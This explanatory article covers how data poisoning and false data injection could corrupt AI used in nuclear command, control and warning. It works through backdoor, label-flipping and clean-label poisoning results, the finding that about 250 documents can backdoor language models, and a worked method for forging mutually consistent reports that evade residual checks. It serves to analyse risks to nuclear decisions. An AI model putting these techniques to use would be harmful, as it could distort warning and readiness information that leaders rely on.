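# Data Poisoning and False Readiness Information in Military AI, and the Risk to Nuclear Decisions

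## What information do nuclear decisions rest on, and where does AI handle it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to receive warning of attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. The people who make those decisions rely almost entirely on reports. For example, an officer may tell a head of state that a satellite has detected the heat of a rocket, that an opponent's submarines have left port, or that a squadron of the state's own missiles has dropped out of contact. Computers have helped to sort and combine such reports for decades. Armed forces are now adding machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, and language models that read and summarise documents.

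An adversary who corrupts AI software, or the data that goes into it, might be able to distort the nuclear decisions that rely on it. One way is data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants. Another is to feed false reports to an intact model once it is in use. Both matter most for readiness information, meaning data on the condition, location and alert level of a state's own forces or an opponent's. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on AI models in laboratories. Nobody has publicly documented a poisoned AI system in any state's nuclear command, and since these systems are mostly secret, much of what anyone can say about the danger is inferred from laboratory results.

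### From sensor to order

The American nuclear command system is the one outsiders know best. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that it comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together these perform five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. They all support the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

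The timings of a response to a missile attack are classified. Published figures are approximate, and most go back to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who spent decades studying launch procedures. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, while one launched from a submarine close to the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes, or less.

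Infrared satellites first detect the hot exhaust of a rocket, within about a minute of launch, and software turns the signal into a track with a launch point, a heading and a probable area of impact. Warning crews then combine that track with data from other satellites and, some minutes later, from ground radars, which can detect the missiles only once they have climbed above the horizon. Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, have about three minutes from the first data to report whether North America is under attack and how confident they are.

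If the assessment is serious, a conference call connects the president with military commanders and advisers. Blair wrote that the briefing on options might last as little as 30 seconds. The president then has the remaining time to decide, perhaps ten minutes in an attack by land-based missiles. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that it was six minutes. Once the president has chosen an option and proved their identity with a code, the Pentagon sends an encrypted order about as long as a social media post. Land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the decision, and submarine missiles could launch about ten minutes later.

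The time pressure comes mainly from launch under attack, the option of firing land-based missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. The missiles sit in fixed silos whose locations an opponent knows, so a president who waits may lose them. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. The United States keeps this option open, although in 2013 the president directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce its role in planning. A president can also decline to use it. Submarines at sea would very probably survive a first strike and could retaliate hours or days later, when the facts were clearer. Bad information in those first minutes is therefore most dangerous when a leader believes that the land-based missiles must be launched immediately or lost.

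A long-standing rule protects this chain against false alarms by requiring that sensors working on different physical principles support a warning before anyone treats it as firm. This is called independent confirmation, or "dual phenomenology" in American usage. For example, an infrared satellite measures heat, while a radar measures reflected radio waves. Sunlight reflected off clouds can cause a satellite to report a rocket, as happened with a Soviet satellite in 1983, but it will not produce a radar echo along the path of a missile. Waiting for radar confirmation uses up minutes that the president would otherwise have.

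### Three streams of information

A leader would want to know more than whether a launch has been detected. The relevant information arrives in three streams, which differ in speed and in how they go wrong.

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun. It comes from satellites and radars within minutes and is close to a plain yes or no. If the system reports an attack when there is none, a leader who trusts the report could start a nuclear war while believing they are responding to one. If the system misses a real attack, or officers dismiss the warning, the state could lose its silos, its bombers on the runway and possibly its leadership, though not its submarines at sea.

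Strategic warning is notice that an opponent may be preparing to attack. Analysts assemble it over hours, days or weeks from signs such as mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, bombers dispersing to other airfields, or unusual communications. (Saltini and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include launch detection.) Information about the opponent's readiness is part of strategic warning. If analysts wrongly conclude that an opponent is preparing to attack, their government might put its own forces on alert, and the other side would then observe that alert and count it as strategic warning of its own. If analysts miss real preparations, their country's forces stay in their peacetime posture, with more submarines in port and more bombers parked together.

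Status reports cover a country's own forces, including which missiles work, which crews are on duty, and which communication links are up. Leaders need this information to judge whether the forces can do what the plans assume. A report that wrongly shows forces as ready gives a leader options that would fail if tried, and may encourage risks that the real state of the force would not justify. Wrongly showing them as unready could be worse. A government that mistakenly believes part of its deterrent is failing may take the failure for sabotage ahead of an attack, or feel pressure to use what still works.

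Independent confirmation works far better for tactical warning than for the other streams. Heat and radio waves are physically separate, so an attacker would have to forge both consistently within minutes. Intelligence analysts also look for a second source, but two reports about an opponent's submarines may both come from the same informant or intercepted message. Maintenance records are even harder to confirm, since a single database entry may be the only evidence that somebody replaced a part.

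### Training, use and where an attacker can interfere

Suppose engineers want a model to separate missile tracks from clutter. They collect 10,000 past tracks, each with a speed, an altitude, a shape and a label, "missile" or "not missile". The model starts with arbitrary internal numbers, called weights, and predicts a label for each track. A training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each error and repeats this until errors are rare. The engineers then usually freeze the weights, test the model on tracks not used in training and install it. The installed model receives a new, unlabelled track and returns something like "missile, 93 per cent".

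The system's output is f(x, d; θ), where θ is the model's weights, x is the report or reading that has just arrived, and d is any documents the system looks up before it answers. A missile classifier has no d, but with many language models, software searches a store of files for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker can target θ, x or d.

| Attack | When it takes place | What the attacker must reach | What it changes |
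|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before use, during training or retraining | The training examples or their labels | The weights (θ) |
| False data injection | During use | A sensor, a data link or someone who files reports | The input (x) |
| Retrieval poisoning | During use, although the false document may have sat in the store for months | The document store, or a source that fills it | The documents consulted (d) |

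Data poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's chosen trigger. False data injection leaves the model unchanged. A sound model that receives a forged report will usually draw a reasonable conclusion from false information, so retesting it will not reveal the attack.

Older software follows rules written by programmers, so it has no learned parameters to poison. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) distinguishes these rules-based systems, which follow a fixed logic and give the same output for the same input, from neural networks, which find patterns in data in ways that people struggle to reconstruct. For example, a programmer can write a rule that classifies any object above a certain speed and altitude as a missile, without using training data. An attacker can still send such a system false readings or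 tamper with its code. A nuclear command's exposure to data poisoning therefore depends on how much of its software has learned from data, whereas false data injection threatens old and new systems alike.

Messmer also notes that little data exists on nuclear crises, which makes a model trained on other crises more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one. Developers can fill part of that gap with simulated data, but the model then learns the assumptions built into the simulation. Training can also continue while a system is in use. If the system regularly retrains on data it has received in service, a false report that misleads it can later become a training example.

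### What AI does in the American system

The AI known to be in service is mostly old and rule-based. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. Planners have traditionally preferred such software because they can predict and check what it will do. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in November 2026, with semi-automated detection and tracking and people interpreting the output.

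The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) draws on a one-day unclassified workshop of 30 specialists, some of them from government, held in February 2025. It reports that the United States uses "classic" rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces, including to combine early-warning data from multiple command centres, and is probably exploring machine learning. The participants could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text or images. They also thought much of the American system was too old to run modern AI in operations.

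Data fusion has gone furthest at NORAD. Drawing on press reports from 2021, Mishra and Reiner describe a system called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for operators. This data was previously kept in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner say Pathfinder helps assess threats faster, but they do not describe it as recommending any nuclear response.

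Work on filtering missile tracks has moved towards machine learning, though the public record does not show that such filters have been deployed. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, and so reduce the number of false tracks. There is a serious case for such tools, because technical faults have caused several past nuclear false alarms. Agahi notes that AI could also check sensor readings for patterns that point to a broken instrument. However, a filter that removes false tracks also determines which tracks officers need not look at. Someone who poisoned it could make it remove real missile tracks or keep false ones.

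The most ambitious publicly known plan, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is still only a request for proposals. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to respond by 24 September 2026. The system would merge live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of missile and space threats. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst who approves each step, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated workflows. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) discusses the request in the context of missile defence, where operators have to ration scarce interceptors. The request itself does not mention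 nuclear command.

Several of its requirements still affect the risk of poisoning. The Defense Innovation Unit wants a record of where data came from (provenance) and documentation of training data that the government can inspect, both of which would help a defender. It also favours simulated data and automated retraining in the field, which give an attacker more opportunities. The engine would also join sensor tracks to intelligence reports, putting tactical and strategic warning through the same software. If officers saw only the merged result, they would no longer have two independent reports, even though the satellite and the radar would still be independent of each other. This is a concern about the design, and no one has reported such a failure.

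In February 2026 the same office also asked for commercial sensors that can track missiles and tell decoys from real threats, and it hopes to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

The Pentagon has adopted AI fastest in intelligence analysis and planning, though for conventional war. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) covers a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a prototype that uses language models and simulations to plan campaigns and anticipate threats. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the Pentagon put a military version of ChatGPT into general service in August 2026 for sensitive but unclassified work. American forces also used AI for intelligence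 analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran.

None of these is formally a nuclear system, but most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, which Saltini and colleagues call the entanglement problem. An estimate of where an opponent's launchers are may start in a conventional intelligence tool and end up in a briefing on strategic warning. AI can therefore influence nuclear decisions through software that isn't designated as nuclear.

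The uses of AI closest to status reporting are in logistics and maintenance. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* lists predictive maintenance, which uses past records to estimate which parts will fail and when, among the service's aims. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, built dozens of prototype applications alongside its operators during the Iran war.

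The clearest nuclear example involves the Minuteman III. The United States keeps 400 of these land-based missiles ready to launch. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that on 24 July the Air Force asked industry about an AI agent that could combine data from roughly 60 disconnected systems, some of them local hard drives. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* adds that the agent would draw on design drawings and maintenance records in near real time. It would start with unclassified data and might later take in secret material. Earlier attempts to centralise these records failed. The request does not involve AI in launching missiles. The agent is still only a request, but the Pentagon has separately awarded a $31 million contract for software to help maintain the missiles.

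Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop broadly agreed that maintenance is a low-risk use of AI. That seems right for accidental errors, because a technician can inspect the equipment and normally has time to do so. It is less clear for deliberate corruption, because commanders rely on maintenance records to judge how many missiles will work, and an attacker could time false entries to surface in a crisis, when there is no time to inspect 400 silos.

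Specialists disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear systems. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, while work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* holds that integration is under way without the necessary safeguards. Saltini and colleagues went further in 2025, judging it highly likely that cutting-edge AI was already entering the system. They based this partly on OpenAI and Anthropic having begun work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. That is weak evidence, because a laboratory can test a language model on research tasks without any warning centre relying on one.

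The head of US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and keep a person in the loop throughout. This testimony describes what the command intends to do, and it is consistent with Scharre and Depp's view that other uses come first. On the public record, learned models are starting to be used in tasks that support nuclear decisions, namely track filtering, intelligence and maintenance, while rule-based software still performs the central warning functions.

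### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

The record is far thinner for every other nuclear state. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as vast, decades old and built for the Cold War, like the American one. China's is simpler and has less old hardware to work around, which they think lets it adopt new technology quickly. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launching on warning, which would make China's leaders more dependent on fast and accurate sensor data. None of this establishes what AI either country has put into its warning or command systems.

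India and Pakistan run compact, centralised systems close to their political capitals, and Saltini and colleagues worry about single points of failure there. Missile flight times between the two countries are also much shorter than between Russia and the United States, leaving less time to question a report. Britain and France rely chiefly on submarines at sea and have little need to launch under attack, so they avoid much of this time pressure. Israel has used an AI system called Gospel to process battlefield data and recommend tactical action. It does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons or describe how it controls them, and North Korea publishes nothing useful on the subject.

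Governments also have to plan despite these gaps. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that states would assume the worst, for instance that an opponent had already connected its early-warning sensors to an automated launch system.

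## How does poisoned training data change what a model learns?

Training fits a model's weights to false examples in the same way as to true ones, so the model makes mistakes when it is used.

Suppose analysts train a simple classifier on past satellite observations of an opponent's missile bases. They give each observation a score, with higher scores for more activity, and label it "routine" or "preparing to launch". The 90 routine observations average 2, and the launch preparations average 8. The classifier sets its threshold halfway between, at 5, and labels anything above that as launch preparation.

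An attacker now adds ten false observations, each with a score of 12 and the label "routine". The routine average rises to (90 × 2 + 10 × 12) / 100 = 3, so the threshold moves to (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5. The classifier then misses real preparations that score between 5 and 5.5, but still catches the more obvious preparations, which score above 5.5.

The change could easily go unnoticed in ordinary testing. The poisoned classifier makes new errors only on preparations that fall in that narrow band. Routine activity in the same band, which used to cause false alarms, now gets the right label. Because most observations are routine, its overall accuracy might even go up.

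The attacker faces a trade-off between using fewer false observations and making them less noticeable. A "routine" base with a score of 12 is busier than the average base preparing to launch, and anyone who plotted the data would notice ten of them. Scores of 7 would attract less attention, but the attacker would need 23 false observations to move the threshold as far. Genuine data also dilutes the attack. With 900 routine observations instead of 90, the ten false ones would move the threshold by only about 0.05.

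Rare events have less of this protection. If the average for launch preparations came from ten observations, adding two false ones with a score of 2 would lower it from 8 to 7. The threshold would fall to 4.5, and the classifier would start to give false alarms.

### The attacker's problem in general form

Modern models can have billions of weights rather than a single threshold. Researchers describe the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) credits this formulation to Mei and Zhu (2015).

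Let D be the honest training examples, each an input x with its correct label y. Let P be the false examples, and let k be the largest number of them that the attacker can add. As before, θ stands for the weights and f(x; θ) for the model's output. The loss L(f(x; θ), y) grows as the output gets further from y.

The inner problem is ordinary training. It finds the weights θ*(P) that fit all the data best, including the false examples:

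θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ L(f(x; θ), y), summed over every (x, y) in D and P

The outer problem belongs to the attacker, who wants the trained model to give wrong answers in particular cases. Let T be a list of those cases, each pairing an input x with the wrong label y′ that the attacker wants:

choose P, with at most k examples, to minimise Σ L(f(x; θ*(P)), y′), summed over every (x, y′) in T

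In the missile-base example, k is 10, T contains preparations that score just above 5, and y′ is "routine". The weights θ are the two class averages, which determine the threshold.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden also needs the model to work normally the rest of the time. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this combined goal as the loss on clean data plus λ times the loss on the attacker's chosen cases. A larger λ gives the attack more weight relative to performance on clean data.

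Solving the outer problem takes a lot of computation, because the attacker must estimate the model that training would produce for each candidate P. Biggio and colleagues managed it in 2012 for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single well-placed false example raised the error rate to between 15 and 20 per cent. The attacker needed to know the learning algorithm and its training data. Many later experiments skip the optimisation and use a fixed procedure, which requires less knowledge but usually more false examples.

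### Label flipping, backdoors and clean labels

In label flipping, an attacker gives some training examples the wrong labels without changing the inputs. If the attacker picks the examples at random, the false labels distort the boundaries between all the classes and make the model less accurate overall.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually changes inputs as well as labels. The attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives those examples the label they want the model to produce. The model still learns the normal patterns, but it also learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's label.

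Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two methods on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing. They trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images, corrupted 5, 10 or 20 per cent of them, and tested the results on 2,000 clean images. Their trigger was a white square, three pixels wide, in the corner of the image. These are the results for digits with 20 per cent of the training images corrupted:

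| Classifier | Accuracy, no poisoning | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

Label flipping lowered the accuracy of the two linear models by five to seven percentage points, a drop developers would probably notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. The backdoor lowered accuracy by about one point at most. Corrupting 5 per cent of the images was enough for the backdoor to succeed at least 96 per cent of the time with every classifier on both sets of images. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, resisted label flipping best but was still completely vulnerable to the backdoor, so a model's resistance to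 one attack does not reliably predict its resistance to the other.

Those success rates are probably higher than an attacker would usually achieve, because the corner of a digit image is normally blank and a white square there is very easy to learn. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that success varied widely with the type of model, the trigger and the training method, and that poisoned models were hard to spot from their performance alone.

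Inspecting the training images could still reveal the wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering the inputs and keeping the labels correct. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint brightness gradient to 30 per cent of the images of the digit 3, all correctly labelled. The trained network classified unaltered digits almost perfectly, but adding the same gradient to a different digit could make the network classify it as a 3.

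This attack needs many poisoned samples, whereas Barni and colleagues note that backdoors with false labels had worked with only 1 to 4 per cent of the samples corrupted. The network can learn to recognise a correctly labelled 3 from its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the gradient trigger. Other clean-label attacks use no trigger. The attacker alters a correctly labelled image until the model's internal representation of it closely resembles that of a chosen target. Training on the altered image then tends to make the model give the target the same label.

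A variant published in June 2026 is closer to the problem of recognising weapons. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) took a kind of object that the classifier had no category for and labelled every example of it as one of the known categories. They suggest that an attacker could use this to make a classifier label a "foe" as a "friend". On a standard set of images of ten kinds of everyday objects and animals, the poisoned classifiers put 93.4 per cent of new images of the hidden kind in the attacker's category. Their accuracy on the known categories was 93.0 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent for clean models. On a harder set of images, the attack succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time.

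The attacker needs no trigger, because the object's ordinary appearance is enough. Standard tests also miss the attack, since they contain only the known categories. If someone applied it to military imagery, the model might classify a new type of mobile launcher as a civilian lorry. But Yang and colleagues mislabelled all the training images of the hidden kind of object, about a tenth of the original data set, and an attacker with less access might be much less successful.

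### Radar and satellite images

Researchers have tried similar attacks on the kinds of images that intelligence analysts use. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes early experiments that used poisoned satellite images to plant backdoors in classifiers of land use and road quality. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi poisoned 30 per cent of their training data in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), which is more than an outsider could normally control.

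The most relevant recent work is on synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Researchers usually test on MSTAR, a set of radar images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other ground vehicles, mostly military.

Hou and colleagues used MSTAR to study federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their images. Each organisation trains a copy on its own data and sends the changed weights to a central server, which averages them. One of the ten participants was malicious. It hid a small bright reflection in some of its images and labelled all of those images as the same vehicle. When the server had no defence, the shared model misclassified 85.2 per cent of images containing the reflection. It got 92.8 per cent of ordinary images right, compared with about 95 per cent without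 an attack.

With three malicious participants, the success rate rose to 98.6 per cent, but ordinary accuracy fell to 83.5 per cent, which would be much easier to notice. Hou and colleagues also point out that the natural graininess of radar images, called speckle, can conceal a faint trigger. In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to design triggers that were effective and hard to see, and tested them on six types of radar classifier for ships and vehicles.

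Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, show that poisoning can also make test results misleading when the test images are altered in the same way as the training images. They trained a model on 6,626 MSTAR radar images of eight vehicle types, and it classified 99.05 per cent of the test images correctly. They then added faint noise to the background of every image, using a different pattern for each vehicle type and leaving the vehicles unchanged. A model trained on the altered images learned to recognise the backgrounds, so it scored 99.86 per cent on test images with the same patterns but only 82.18 per cent on the originals.

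A developer who took both training and test images from this poisoned collection would have seen a slight improvement. But few attackers could alter every image, so the experiment is better evidence of how testing can fail than of how easy poisoning is.

There is less public work on infrared sensors. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) covers backdoors in thermal-camera software that detects people and vehicles, and describes attacks in this field as little explored. Detecting a pedestrian with a thermal camera is very different from detecting a rocket plume from orbit.

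### How much poison a large language model needs

Clean data diluted the attack on the missile-base classifier. Researchers used to expect it to dilute attacks on language models too, and they measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If they were right, the largest models would be the safest, because they train on so much text that an attacker would have to forge a huge amount to poison even 0.1 per cent of it.

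In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights), and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers aimed to make the models write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

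A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

One likely reason is that clean text does not contain the trigger and so teaches a language model almost nothing about what should follow it. In the missile-base example, by contrast, accurate and false observations are averaged together, so each accurate one weakens the attack. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

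Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the backdoor worked, which depended far more on the number of poisoned examples.

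The result is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. A subtler one, such as understating an opponent's readiness in otherwise sensible reports, might take many more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that commercial models then go through. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since examined AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write text.

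### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers were lists of numbers with no German in them. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions. The copy never answered in German, whether or not the question mentioned Michael.

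They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

Lists of numbers can pass a preference for German from one model to another because the two models start with identical weights. Training one on the other's output makes them more alike, even in ways the output does not show. Surprisingly, the transfer needed clean lists as well as poisoned ones. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and with 20 times as many poisoned lists, the model produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. When unrelated instructions and answers replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German.

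Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the data does not show which of them goes with German. Training favours small changes to the weights, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task accounts for far more of the text than a single name. The trained model therefore does not learn to use German in conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any influence from German, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German influence in the poisoned lists.

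Let S be the share of the original model's German habit that appears in conversations with Michael. Then:

S = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q·n<sub>c</sub>))

Here n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name, respectively, and c is much larger. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 to illustrate the pattern. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, S is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The second figure is close to the measured 72 per cent, but this is not strong evidence for the formula because the constants were only illustrative. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma, learned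 the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

The effect also occurs in image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and fine-tuned a small classifier on these and ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the patch was added to new images, the classifier misread 0 to 4 almost every time but read only 9.8 per cent of the other digits as 7. That figure rose to 60.5 per cent after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, so in this case clean data spread the backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned.

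Anyone who vets training data in batches could miss a backdoor, because a batch that looks harmless when tested by itself could still plant one once developers merge it with good data. Suppose one radar station supplies corrupted tracks in a slightly unusual format. A model might then learn from other stations' clean tracks to make the attacker's errors only on data from that station. This is an extrapolation, since Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and a digit classifier, mostly with a single trigger name. The effect also appeared only within a certain range. With too few poisoned examples, the model did not learn the backdoor, however much clean data they added.

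### What carries over to a warning system

Nobody has published a poisoning experiment on a nuclear warning model. The experiments so far have used digits, everyday objects, radar images of vehicles and general text, and the poisoned models produced gibberish, German or wrong labels. The results are relevant to the newer track filters, intelligence tools and maintenance assistants, but not to rule-based warning software.

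Even the radar results may be weak evidence about real operations. Milligan's *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* notes that researchers have relied on MSTAR for more than two decades and that modern models often exceed 95 per cent accuracy on it, which raises doubts about how representative it is. A backdoor that works on these images, where each vehicle is centred in the frame, might fail on an image of a launcher half hidden under trees.

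Getting the trigger to the model is another obstacle. A researcher can add a white square to an image file, but an attacker would have to make a real missile or vehicle show the trigger to a sensor, or tamper with the data on its way to the model. An attack without a trigger would avoid this problem, as would a trigger that occurs naturally in a crisis, such as an unusually large number of simultaneous tracks. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, warns of such "dormant" poisoning, which stays inactive until a crisis or a particular situation sets it off. It would be hard to find in peacetime testing, but none of the experiments described here used this kind of trigger.

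Secrecy also helps the defender, because many of the most efficient attacks assume that the attacker knows the model and its training data. That knowledge would be difficult to get for a classified system. Secrecy is not complete protection, since the malicious participant in Hou and colleagues' experiment could not see anyone else's data.

The largest difference may be the need for simulated data. No state has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, and test launches provide few examples, often of a country's own missiles. Training data for missile-warning models is not public, but radar imaging has the same shortage of real data. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (2025) describes a growing use of synthetic data in that field, where publicly available measurements are scarce.

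Training on simulated data makes some attacks harder. A government can generate this data on its own closed network, so planting 250 documents on the public web would not affect the data. The government can also simulate many examples of rare events, so that two or three false ones no longer change what the model learns.

But an attacker with access to the simulator could corrupt the training data by changing one setting, without forging individual examples. Suppose the change raised the average score of simulated launch preparations from 8 to 10. The missile-base classifier would then put its threshold at 6 and miss real preparations scoring between 5 and 6. The false data would contain no outliers or wrong labels. If the developers also tested the classifier on simulated data, it would pass, just as Scharf and colleagues' model did on images with the altered backgrounds. Developers can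 check the simulator against some independent data from real test launches and space launches, but they cannot tell from those whether it is right about a large attack.

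## How can false readiness reports mislead a sound model?

A correctly trained model will still give wrong answers if someone feeds it false information. The missile-base classifier learns a threshold of 5 from accurate data. Suppose a base is preparing to launch and should score 8, but an attacker alters the report so that it scores 3. The classifier outputs "routine", which is the correct label for a score of 3.

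Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that false data injection of this kind, such as spoofing sensor data, could lead commanders to misidentify a target or misjudge a situation.

Comparing reports with each other is an obvious defence, and it works well against accidents because a broken sensor's reading or a typing error will rarely match the other reports. But an attacker can change several reports so that they match.

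### Lies that add up

The mathematics of how false reports can mislead a sound model comes from research on electricity grids. Control centres use software that estimates the state of the grid from meter readings and raises an alarm if the readings are inconsistent. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed how an attacker could send false readings without triggering the alarm.

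The same method works for counts of missiles. Let x be the true state, meaning the numbers that commanders want to know. (In the earlier formulas, x was a model's input.) Let z be the list of reports, and let e be the small honest errors in them. The matrix H describes what each report should be for any given state. Then:

z = Hx + e

The software knows z and H and has to estimate x. It uses least squares, which means choosing the estimate x̂ that makes the sum of the squared differences between z and Hx̂ as small as possible. The size of the remaining mismatch is the residual:

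r = ‖z − Hx̂‖

This is the square root of that smallest sum. If r is above a threshold τ, the software raises an alarm.

Suppose two bases have 10 and 14 ready missiles. Each base reports its own number, and headquarters separately reports a total of 24. Under H's three rules, the first report should equal the first base's count, the second should equal the second base's count, and the third should equal the sum of the two counts.

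| Reports (first base, second base, total) | Estimate for the two bases | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 24 | 10 and 14 | 0 |
| 4, 14, 24 | 6 and 16 | 3.5 |
| 4, 14, 18 | 4 and 14 | 0 |

In the second row, an attacker has changed the first base's report from 10 to 4. No pair of numbers fits all three reports. The closest pair, 6 and 16, misses each report by 2, so the residual is √(2² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.5. The residual shows that something is wrong, but not which report is false, since all three are off by the same amount. In the third row, the attacker has also changed the total to 18. All three reports now fit, so the software accepts that the first base has only 4 ready missiles.

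To see why this works in general, let a be the list of false amounts that the attacker adds to the reports. Suppose the attacker picks a false change in the state, c, and sets a = Hc. The least-squares estimate then moves by exactly c, and the new mismatch is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual stays the same however large c is. In the example, c is (−6, 0) and a is (−6, 0, −6). In effect, the attacker imagines a different situation and changes each report to what it would have been in that situation.

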